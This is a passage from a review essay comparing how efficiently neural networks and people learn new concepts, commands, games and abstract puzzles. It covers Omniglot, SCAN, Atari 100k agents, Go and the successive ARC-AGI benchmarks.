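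Several groups tried to cover more of the tasks by combining neural networks with an explicit model of strokes. Feinman and Lake kept the idea of a drawing program but used networks to learn which strokes tend to follow which. Their model had a 5.7% error rate in recognition and handled four of the five tasks, all but inventing characters for a given alphabet. They assessed its drawings by eye and left tests with human judges for later. *Character Generation through Self-Supervised Vectorization* (2022) describes a drawing agent that handles parsing and all three generation tasks without recordings of human strokes. The model in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) also learned from images alone, and it matched the best existing results on a subset of the tasks that included recognition. These hybrids support the critics'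 advice to represent strokes explicitly. They also show that a system can discover the strokes itself if its designer builds in the concept of a stroke.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections, drew well without such a hint. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) trained them to produce variations on a single drawing, then measured how varied the results were and how often another network recognized them. On both Omniglot and a larger collection of quick sketches, diffusion models came closer to people than older kinds of image generator did. But on a finer measure, which compared each drawing with the example it was based on, the models still could not combine originality and recognizability as well as people did.

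The larger collection was necessary partly because Omniglot is a poor test of invention, since its organizers had asked contributors to copy each character as accurately as they could. Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) followed up on the sketches in *Latent Representation Matters* by changing how the network compresses images before it learns to draw. One successful change pulled all drawings of a concept toward a typical example of it. They concluded that the gap between people and machines in one-shot drawing was "almost closed".

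That conclusion concerns only one task. The networks trained on 550 sketch concepts with 500 drawings each, or 275,000 drawings, before they saw the new example. For Omniglot, the researchers held back only three characters per alphabet, so the networks had already trained on other characters from every alphabet in the test. The networks have therefore nearly achieved one-shot drawing, but through extensive training on similar drawings.

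At the opposite extreme, Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, used no background alphabets, though they did tune a few settings on other characters. Their system treats the inked pixels of one character as points scattered around roughly ten centers, and generates more points in the same pattern to get a fuller version of the character. It recognizes a character by measuring how much two such versions overlap, with a penalty for the parts that don't match. To draw, it trains a small network on hundreds of these versions and thins the output to clean lines.

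The system was right on only 71% of recognition trials with 20 characters from one alphabet. Yet 20 human judges could not reliably pick out its drawings. They were right 52% of the time and slightly preferred the machine's work, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Even so, a system with no information about pen movements passed a test that the critics had used as evidence of causal understanding, so fooling the judges takes less understanding than the test's designers had hoped. The system also does not attempt parsing, the most direct test of whether it can work out how a person drew a character.

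No one appears to have published a test of a current multimodal model, one that handles both images and text, on all five original tasks. Recent work comes close to parts of the challenge. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) covers one-shot recognition of other unfamiliar images, including Egyptian hieroglyphs, industrial parts and signs from Arabic sign language. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports 90% accuracy on Omniglot characters for a transformer whose main layers were trained only on random numbers. But that experiment used one drawing of each character, so the model never had to recognize a character in someone else's handwriting. Even a full test of a current model would be hard to interpret, because the dataset has been public since 2015 and its alphabets appear in an online encyclopedia, so the model may have seen the characters in training.

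In 2017, Lake and his co-authors thought that a concentrated effort might meet this challenge within a few years. A network passed the recognition test about four years later, but apparently no system since Bayesian Program Learning has done all five tasks at a human level. Most researchers worked on recognition alone, so the concentrated effort never happened, and the forecast is best marked as unsettled.

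### SCAN and the verb "jump"

Recognizing a character tests whether a learner can form a new concept, and SCAN tests whether it can then combine that concept with others. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a miniature language of 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct sequence for "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backward, before acting. "Thrice" repeats an action three times, and "and" joins the two halves in order.

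Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading technique in machine translation. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One of the networks reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, about 840 examples. These networks could learn from limited data as long as the test commands resembled the training commands.

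The networks failed when the test differed from the training in a systematic way. In one experiment, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands between 24 and 48. For instance, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25. "Jump around left" means turning left and jumping four times, so doing it twice takes 16 actions, and the walking takes nine. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right on average. This rose to 60.2% when the experimenters gave it the correct length, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

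In another experiment, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", which people find trivial. The recurrent networks failed badly, and a standard version of the transformer, the newer design behind today's language models, later got 99.27% of such commands wrong.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" can combine with other words. A rule that "jump" always stands alone would fit the data perfectly. People assume that a new verb behaves like other verbs, but the networks had no such prior. As with Marcus's copying network, more examples of the same kind would not have supplied one.

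Lake and Baroni suggested that this weakness might partly explain why networks need so much data. It evidently didn't stop networks from being useful, since recurrent networks were translating real sentences well in the same period, although most sentences occur only once even in a very large collection of text. A network that can't infer how "jump" combines with other words can still learn the combinations if it has enough text, so failing SCAN is better evidence of inefficiency than of a limit on what networks can learn.

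Success on SCAN was just as poor a guide to broad ability. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reviews methods that scored nearly perfectly on SCAN and on COGS, a similar test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. Some generated extra training data. Others drastically changed the network's design, and nobody had shown that those designs worked at scale outside such tests.

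Researchers also made the tests harder. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes versions of SCAN whose training and test commands differ as much as possible in how they combine their parts. On *CFQ*, a set of questions to a database, transformers did well on familiar structures and much worse on new ones, according to the survey in *CompoST* (2025).

### What the 2023 result did to the argument

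Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported a network that could handle "jump". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes a small standard transformer with 1.4 million weights and no symbolic parts. They changed the training, giving the network 100,000 practice episodes, each with its own randomly generated language, a few example instructions and some new ones to carry out. Memorizing a word's meaning was useless because the meaning changed in the next episode. The network could do well only by working out meanings from each episode's examples and combining them.

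Lake and Baroni then gave people and the network the same test in an invented language. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax fep" produces three red circles. After seeing 14 examples, 25 people got 80.7% of new instructions right. The network, with its weights frozen, got 82.4% right when the researchers sampled its answers at random, and the best of ten training runs got 100% right when they took its most probable answers. On instructions that needed longer answers than any of the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network got 77.8%.

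The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, such as treating every word as the name of one circle. This is weaker evidence of similarity because the researchers had mixed such mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate. Preparation also differed greatly, despite the equal number of examples. The network had trained on up to 1.4 million examples from related languages, while the people had a lifetime of ordinary language but no practice at this game.

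For SCAN, Lake and Baroni varied the episodes by swapping word meanings between them. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on the "jump" test and from 51.13% to 0.04% on new combinations with "around right". On the COGS tests that involve new words, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

The result supports one part of the critique and undermines another. The same transformer failed almost completely after ordinary training, so it did lack a skill, and it performed far better once it had that skill. But within this small domain, practice on many related tasks was enough to teach the skill, so it did not have to be built into the network. Lake and his co-authors had doubted that such practice would be enough, though they had not ruled it out.

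The network's success still depended on the researchers, who wrote the rules that generated the practice languages and knew in advance which kind of generalization it would need. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that children do not learn this way, though they think children may improve at combining words through practice. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect in a different task, where a network could handle combinations of colors and animals that were missing from its examples after meta-learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters can reply that the trained network may be running a symbol system, and test scores alone cannot settle whether it is. But the forecast that standard networks could not learn to use a new word systematically no longer holds, because one learned to do so through meta-learning.

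The 2023 network got every command wrong on the SCAN test with longer action sequences, and it also failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning helps only when a new problem resembles the practice problems. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained directly on SCAN still fail on longer sequences and new command templates, and that giving them a library of the relevant patterns hardly helps unless they are also trained to use it. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compared training on correct answers with training on rewards. Rewards worked better, but accuracy fell with both methods as the required sequence grew beyond about 26 actions.

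A pretrained language model passed the length test by another route in 2022, a year before the small network built to be systematic failed it completely. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google, describes a prompt that showed an OpenAI model how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve them in turn. With 14 worked examples, the model got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN tested, including the length test. The same model got 16% when the prompt only demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, so it was not simply recalling published answers. If only the examples in the prompt are counted, this is very efficient learning, since earlier systems had trained on more than 15,000. It is very inefficient if the count starts from a blank model, because this one had first trained on an enormous amount of text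 and code. The researchers also supplied the method of decomposition, which a person would be expected to find unaided.

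## Learning games from little play

Learning a video game is harder to test cleanly than learning a character or an invented command, because the player has to work out the rules and the goal while playing. But practice is easy to measure, in hours. Lake and colleagues chose the Atari game Frostbite for their second challenge and added two more challenges based on the board game Go.

### The Frostbite challenge

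In Frostbite, released in 1983, the player jumps between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe turns it blue and adds a piece to an igloo. Fish earn extra points, while geese, polar bears and the water are deadly. Once the igloo is finished, the player must reach it before time runs out. A good player plans several jumps ahead because the floes never stop moving.

In 2015, DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a model-free system that learned Atari games from the screen image and the score. Trained separately on 49 games, it reached human level or better on 29. Lake and colleagues pointed out that DQN practiced each game for 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the professional gamer who served as the human benchmark and had about two hours per game. DQN also replayed each recorded frame about eight more times. On Frostbite, it still scored less than 10%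 of what the professional scored.

Improved versions soon reached 83% and then 96%. Lake and colleagues objected to how long the learning took, and had not claimed that the low score was a limit. After two hours, the version that eventually reached 83% was below 3.5%, where random play would get about 1.5%. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231. Two of the critics then tried the game themselves. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, both beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice. Two motivated researchers do not represent the public, but a more representative sample would hardly have closed a gap of that size.

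"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also called for learners that can switch goals without retraining. Its example goals for the Atari game Frostbite included getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 300 points without going over, touching every ice floe exactly once, and finishing each level at the last possible moment. It predicted that even changing the objects' colors would ruin the network's play. The game's score can show how fast a system learns but not whether it can switch goals, so speed and flexibility need to be judged separately.

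### Fifty thousand games of Go

Before it beat Lee Sedol, AlphaGo trained on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts. It then played perhaps 100 million or more games against itself, in several rounds of 30 million. Lake and colleagues estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his life. They asked what it would take to build a program that reached professional level from that many.

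They also asked whether a program could adapt to changed rules without being reprogrammed. Go players have invented versions on triangular boards, on a torus and on a street map of Milton Keynes, and in one version the first player to capture a stone wins. A skilled player can adjust to these variants without relearning the game.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was still far from the 50,000-game target. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it trained on 21 million games, which would take a professional playing five a day about 11,500 years. DeepMind had little reason to use fewer, because a program that knows the rules can easily generate more games by playing itself. The total therefore does not show how well a program designed to learn from fewer games could play, and it has no bearing on the rule variants. Both Go challenges are best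 marked as unsettled.

### How a learned model saves play

The program isn't given the rules of Atari games, so it can only practice by playing them. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent (a program that chooses actions) 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play per game, roughly what the professional had. Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero for this benchmark, starting from MuZero, a model-based system that learns the rules for itself.

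MuZero first compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called a state. One part of the network predicts the next state and reward for each possible action. Other parts suggest promising actions and estimate how many points the player can expect from a given state. Before each move, the system searches by using these predictions to simulate sequences of actions, exploring the most promising ones further. The search usually finds better moves than the network first suggested, so training adjusts the network to suggest those moves next time. The agent can therefore learn about many moves it never made from one moment of real play.

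With only two hours of play, though, MuZero's median score was just 23% of the human level. Ye and colleagues identified three causes.

The first was a shortage of information. MuZero's model learned from rewards, which are rare in many games, and from rough estimates of future rewards. EfficientZero is also trained to make each state it predicts match the state it computes from the next real screen. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so every frame provides much more to learn from. This change mattered most, as LeCun's comparison of training signals would suggest. Without it, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 1.94 times the human level to 0.88.

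The second cause was that the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, anyone can see that a paddle that stays still will miss the ball, but it is hard to tell in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over the next several steps. The third cause was that records of play go out of date. An agent with little data has to keep learning from its early play, and the points it earned then are a poor guide to what it could earn now. EfficientZero takes only the first few rewards from an old record and uses a fresh search to estimate the rest. Removing either of these changes reduced the mean score to about 1.5.

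The complete system beat the professional's score in 14 of the 26 games, with a median of 1.09. DQN had a median of 0.96 on the same games, after 500 times as much play.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation needed for search by sampling some of the possible actions and concentrating on the best of them. It also relied more on imagined play to re-estimate the value of old positions. It beat the professional in 15 games, with a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29.

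This result supports parts of both positions in the 2017 debate. The agent builds a model and plans with it, as the critics recommended, but it learns the model from the screen, as Botvinick and his colleagues at DeepMind preferred. The comparison also puts the network at an unusual disadvantage, because it starts with random weights and has only two hours of experience, while the professional came with a lifetime of it. By 2024, the gap in how much real play each needed had disappeared in those 15 games.

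The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to counting only real play. He argued on the forum LessWrong that the millions of games AlphaZero needed would remain an important fact about it even if nearly all of them had taken place "in its head". A person who replays a chess game mentally has stopped paying attention to the world, so for people imagined practice replaces real experience rather than adding to it. Someone training a robot is limited by the number of real trials and can reasonably ignore the imagined ones. Byrnes's objection is a good one when comparing learning methods, though no one knows how much people rehearse without noticing. Lake and colleagues themselves suggested that the brain might train its fast habits on simulated experience, perhaps in dreams.

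### Why the mean and median differ

The benchmark converts each game's points to a common scale:

normalized score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human professional gets 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human scores are those of the professional in the 2015 DQN study. The table gives the unscaled points for seven games. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a model-free agent from 2023 with a large network. It learns intensively from each frame but does not plan.

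| Game | Random play | Professional | EfficientZero | BBF | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 | 370.6 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 13,004 | 13,341 | 22,774 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 296 | 2,385 | 1,136 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,100 | 1,233 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 97 | 41 | 100 |

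EfficientZero V2 has a normalized score of about 14 in Breakout and about 12 in Demon Attack. Those two games add about one point to the mean over 26 games. The median doesn't depend on how high the agent scores in its best games, so 1.29 is a better guide to its performance in a typical game. The reported mean and median are both inexact, since the per-game scores in the same paper give a mean of about 2.7 and a median of about 1.2.

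EfficientZero V2 scored below the professional in 11 games, which the median doesn't show. In Private Eye it got 100 points to the professional's 69,571, and in Freeway, where the player scores by crossing a busy road, it got none. A model learned from experience can't include a reward the agent has never found. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering observed that the worst results come in long games with rare rewards, where an agent has to explore for a long time before earning any.

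Frostbite is also among the 11. EfficientZero scored 7% of the professional's points, EfficientZero V2 26% and BBF 55%. BBF scored highest although the critics had chosen Frostbite partly because it seemed to require planning. After two hours of play, BBF scored higher than the improved 2016 network had after 231 hours. The test conditions were not identical, but this is still roughly a hundredfold reduction in playing time. BBF remains well short of the two critics, who passed the professional's score in under 20 minutes.

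Progress on the benchmark as a whole has been slower since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2 as the best system in July 2025, and an agent described in *NASDAQ* (2026) reached a mean of only 0.93 and a median of 0.34. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) improved BBF by averaging the estimates of five copies. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96, just below the professional's score. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that easy games such as Breakout can't dominate. A single network of about the same total size scored only 0.72, so the gain did not come from size alone.

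Other researchers still use large amounts of play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports results on a set of challenging Atari games after 200 million frames of each, as many as DQN had in 2015.

Deep networks have learned to play a little over half of the Atari games as well as the professional, with no more real play than the professional had. They fell short in Frostbite in these comparisons, where the best score after two hours of play was about 55% of the professional's.

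### What people bring to a new game

The critics attributed people's speed at learning games to what they already know. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues removed some of that advantage. According to the LessWrong essay, they disguised a simple platform game in several ways. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, hid the ladders in background textures, made objects with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction. Most of these changes slowed players substantially. When the researchers masked the main cues about objects all at once, finishing time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorizing moves.

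Dubey and colleagues tested a learning agent on a smaller version of the game. Hiding what objects were or which surfaces the agent could use had little effect, because it had never known things like what ladders are for. It learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

Part of people's advantage therefore comes from a match between the game and its players. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers make video games so that people can learn them. A tenfold slowdown is large, but it does not account for a gap of several hundred times, even allowing for the two figures coming from different games. Players of the disguised game could also still use much of what they knew, such as how to see, how to navigate and that objects persist. The experiment shows that priors matter a great deal, but not whether they explain all of people's advantage.

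Tsividis and colleagues tried the opposite approach in 2021 and gave a machine some of these priors. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting program, EMPA, which builds a theory of a game as a list of rules about what happens when one kind of object touches another. EMPA uses the rules to simulate the results of its actions, and explores to find out which rules are right. In many games it learned about as fast as people, while deep reinforcement learning was far slower.

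EMPA is the best evidence from games that the critics' ingredients are enough for fast learning. Like their character-drawing program, however, it started with a lot of built-in knowledge. It wrote its theories in the Video Game Description Language, a notation for simple games built around collisions, and could learn only games whose rules this notation could express. It also planned too slowly for complicated games.

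Ahmed and colleagues, including two of the four researchers who wrote the 2016 critique, replaced this notation with Python, a general programming language. Their system, TheoryCoder, uses a large language model to write a program that predicts what each action will do. The system uses the program to make a plan and tries it, and the language model corrects the program when a prediction fails. TheoryCoder did better than language models that planned directly, in several puzzle games including Baba Is You, where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The researchers still supplied general concepts such as "move to", but the game's detailed rules now came from a pretrained neural network. This makes it harder to treat theory building and deep learning as competing approaches.

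### Reasoning models and people on unfamiliar games

A language model can also play a game itself, with no program in between. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave leading models the controls and objectives of ten video games from the 1990s, and the best two completed only 0.48% of the games on average. Pausing each game while the model was thinking raised the figure to just 1.6%, on a smaller set of games.

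*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people learning the same unfamiliar games. It used recordings of 32 adults who had each learned six simple grid games while in a brain scanner. Players saw colored squares instead of pictures that suggested what things were, so the games lacked many of the cues that Dubey and colleagues had removed. Each game had nine one-minute levels, which introduced new rules along the way.

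Botos and colleagues gave the games to eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer. After every move, a model received a text list of each object's color and position. It had access to the whole game so far and its own earlier reasoning, but its weights did not change. A model had to win a level twice in a row to advance, and the researchers trimmed the human records to match this rule.

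They counted the steps each player took to win a level for the first time, then measured the distance between each system's distribution of step counts and the human one, with zero meaning a perfect match. The reasoning models' distances ranged from 0.28 to 0.65, and EMPA's was 0.49. EfficientZero V2, the most efficient of the Atari agents, scored 3.22 and a relative of DQN scored 3.07, because both needed orders of magnitude more steps. EfficientZero V2 had matched a professional's two hours of play in many Atari games, but people needed only minutes in these games, and it could not match that.

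The models won a smaller share of levels than people, who solved 75% of those they attempted. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% and the weakest 11%, while EMPA solved 64%. The close match in speed to a first win covers only levels that were won, so it excludes those the models failed to solve. The models also learned less from winning. People took a median of 32 steps to win a level again, and the models took between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

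The text format also helped the models because they did not have to interpret images. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave models the screen images and rules of 20 Atari games and paused the action while they chose their moves. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some kept repeating old moves regardless of what the new images showed. Agents trained on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where the researchers could compare them. But those agents had practiced their game at length and the models had not, so the result measures skill more than speed of learning. The models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were also no longer the newest when the paper appeared.

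Another test of learning is whether a player keeps improving over repeated plays of the same game. Guo, Ju and colleagues (*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, 2026) had 32 people each play one of three games at least 11 times: four in a row, a small version of Othello, or a puzzle about trapping a cat. Beginners at Othello tend to take the move that flips the most discs, which often leaves them worse off later. With practice, 10 of the 11 Othello players got better at the positions where the choice mattered most, and the results in the other two games were similar.

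Guo and colleagues then ran four kinds of language agent designed to learn from their own experience, for example by saving lessons from earlier games. Over 128 games, the agents improved only in bursts and often got worse again. They could state sound principles, such as checking for threats, and then ignore them when choosing a move. The researchers did not test agents whose weights were trained on these games, and such agents might have retained what they learned. The finding is therefore evidence against these ways of storing experience, and much weaker evidence against neural networks in general.

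On the levels they can win, the best reasoning models learn unfamiliar games in about as few steps as people do. But they do so only after pretraining on vast amounts of text, and they still win fewer levels than people. That text may have covered similar games, since the notation behind these games has been public since 2013. ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of unfamiliar games, belongs to a series designed to make such prior exposure less useful.

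### Changing the goal

There is much less evidence about the critics' second demand. The two-hour benchmark scores agents only by the game's own points. Ahmed and colleagues note that older deep learning agents failed even when researchers made small changes to a game, as Lake and colleagues would have expected.

A model-based agent ought to do better, since how ice floes move doesn't depend on what the player wants. EfficientZero's model does contain information of this kind. When Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to turn its predicted states back into pictures, the pictures roughly matched the screens that followed. But the agent's search also uses its estimates of future points and its habits of play, both learned while pursuing a high score. To aim for exactly 300 points, it would need at least a new way to value each position. EMPA and TheoryCoder are better placed because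 they keep rules separate from goals, so a planner can use the same rules to pursue a new goal.

A user can easily give a language model a new goal by changing the prompt. Fu and colleagues found that a short instruction to stay alive could change both how long a model survived and how many points it scored. This does not show that a model can carry out an arbitrary goal well. A model that misjudges which way an ice floe is moving will struggle to touch every floe exactly once, even if it understands the request.

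It is therefore still unclear whether the critics were right about flexible goals. A fair test would be to take a system that already plays Frostbite well, give it the goals on the critics' list with no further training, and compare its performance with that of people who have had the same amount of practice.

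## Abstract puzzles built to defeat memorized skill

A high score on the games or the handwritten characters could come from quick learning or long preparation, and the score alone did not show which. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, treated this as the central fault in how researchers tested AI. He argued that a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can reach any level of skill at a task. Skill at chess is much better evidence of the ability to learn in a person than in a machine, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong human player must have learned it. Chollet published a set of puzzles meant to measure the learning itself.

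### Intelligence as a rate of learning

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Reduced to its main parts, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also weights each task by how much it matters. Experience is what the learner takes in during practice, and generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from that practice.

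He measured all three against the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough. Call that program S. H(S) is its length in bits, and H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when x is already available. Then:

- priors = [H(S) − H(S | learner at the start)] ÷ H(S)
- experience = sum over practice steps of [H(S | learner) − H(S | learner and new data)] ÷ H(S)
- generalization difficulty = H(S | learner at the start and simplest program that fits the practice) ÷ H(S)

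Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with knowledge worth 300 of those bits, gets another 200 from practice, and has to work out the remaining 500. If it reaches full skill, its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 1. A second learner starts with the same knowledge but absorbs so little from each example that it needs 700 bits from practice in all to reach the same skill, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7), or 0.5.

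The two learners differ only in how much experience they needed, which makes one half as intelligent as the other under Chollet's definition. Marcus had listed the need for data as one of ten concerns about deep learning. For Chollet, needing more data to reach the same result is what it means to be less intelligent, once priors are equal. His definition does not support the claim that deep learning has a ceiling, however, because enough data can make up for inefficient learning.

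Chollet presented this definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) includes efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

The formula also counts data differently from the blank-start count. It includes only information relevant to the task, so it barely penalizes a language model for having read a million recipes before solving a geometric puzzle, but heavily penalizes it for having trained on a million similar puzzles. No program can calculate the length of a shortest program in general, so nobody can work out the score of a real system. Chollet's test approximates the idea by giving everyone the same few examples, listing the priors it assumes and keeping the test puzzles secret.

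### What a puzzle looks like

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The example below simplifies one of Chollet's. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B | · · · R B |
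| Second example | B · · R · | B R · · · |
| Test | R R · · · · B | ? |

The first example fits the rule "move red three cells to the right", but the second doesn't. Both examples fit "put one red cell next to the blue one", but that rule gives the wrong answer in the test, where red is two cells long. A person tends to see the two red cells as a single object that slides until it touches the blue cell, and answers · · · · R R B. The examples don't show that touching cells of the same color belong together, so the solver has to assume it.

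Real puzzles are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors and an average of 3.3 examples per puzzle. The solver has to get the grid's size and every cell right, and Chollet allowed three tries. He limited the required priors to the ideas psychologists think infants have about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. No puzzle needs language or knowledge of the world.

The first human baseline came from only three people, all with high IQs. At least one of them solved each puzzle, which shows that the puzzles are solvable but is little evidence of how an average person would do. Chollet thought a typical person could solve most of them without practice, and hoped to collect proper data later.

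He also wrote in 2019 that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning. He guessed that a system able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative" and warned that the test might have shortcuts he had not foreseen.

### From near zero to o3

Chollet and a partner later set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and competitions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning program in the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%. The program used almost no learning. It tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and most entrants copied this approach for the next three years.

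Language models did much worse. By Chollet's account, their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while developers enormously increased the models' size and training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that the newest models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026 if they answered without reasoning first.

Scores rose sharply in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition result went from 33% to 55.5% that year, although the later paper gives 53.5%. In December, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, or more than $3,000 a puzzle at the same rate. ARC Prize later raised its estimate of o3's price about tenfold. An average person takes about 30 seconds a puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed.

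### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, or made the solver work out what a symbol stood for. ARC Prize tested it on more than 400 untrained people to confirm that every puzzle was solvable. They took about five minutes per puzzle on average, ten times as long as on the first version.

The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24.03%, and ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so none of these teams could use a leading company's model during the test.

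ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, with no instructions and no stated goal. It has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then finish a series of levels that build on one another. The score for a level is

(human actions ÷ system's actions)²

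with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. Because exploration uses up actions too, the score reflects how little experience of a new game a system needs. This makes it the games' equivalent of the prompt count.

The human testing was much more careful this time. ARC Prize brought members of the public to a center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game. A game qualified if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt, and many games had six or more finishers. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

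ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical participant would score 100%. Around half of those who finish a level take more actions than the baseline, and taking twice as many earns only 25% for that level. Some people never finish. A system that scores 100% has done better than most of the people who tried the games.

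The best model score when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.50%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July, the best verified score was still only 7.78% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the next jump, in September. The table combines these results with the December scores Faisal reports, all on the semi-private set of 55 games.

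| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit. The standard setup is better for ranking models because it treats all companies' models alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves and the adapter contains no hints about the games.

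With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. The human players cost ARC Prize less than $25 a game. In the standard setup, more reasoning made Astra cheaper because the model wasted fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort.

### Which routes count as efficient learning

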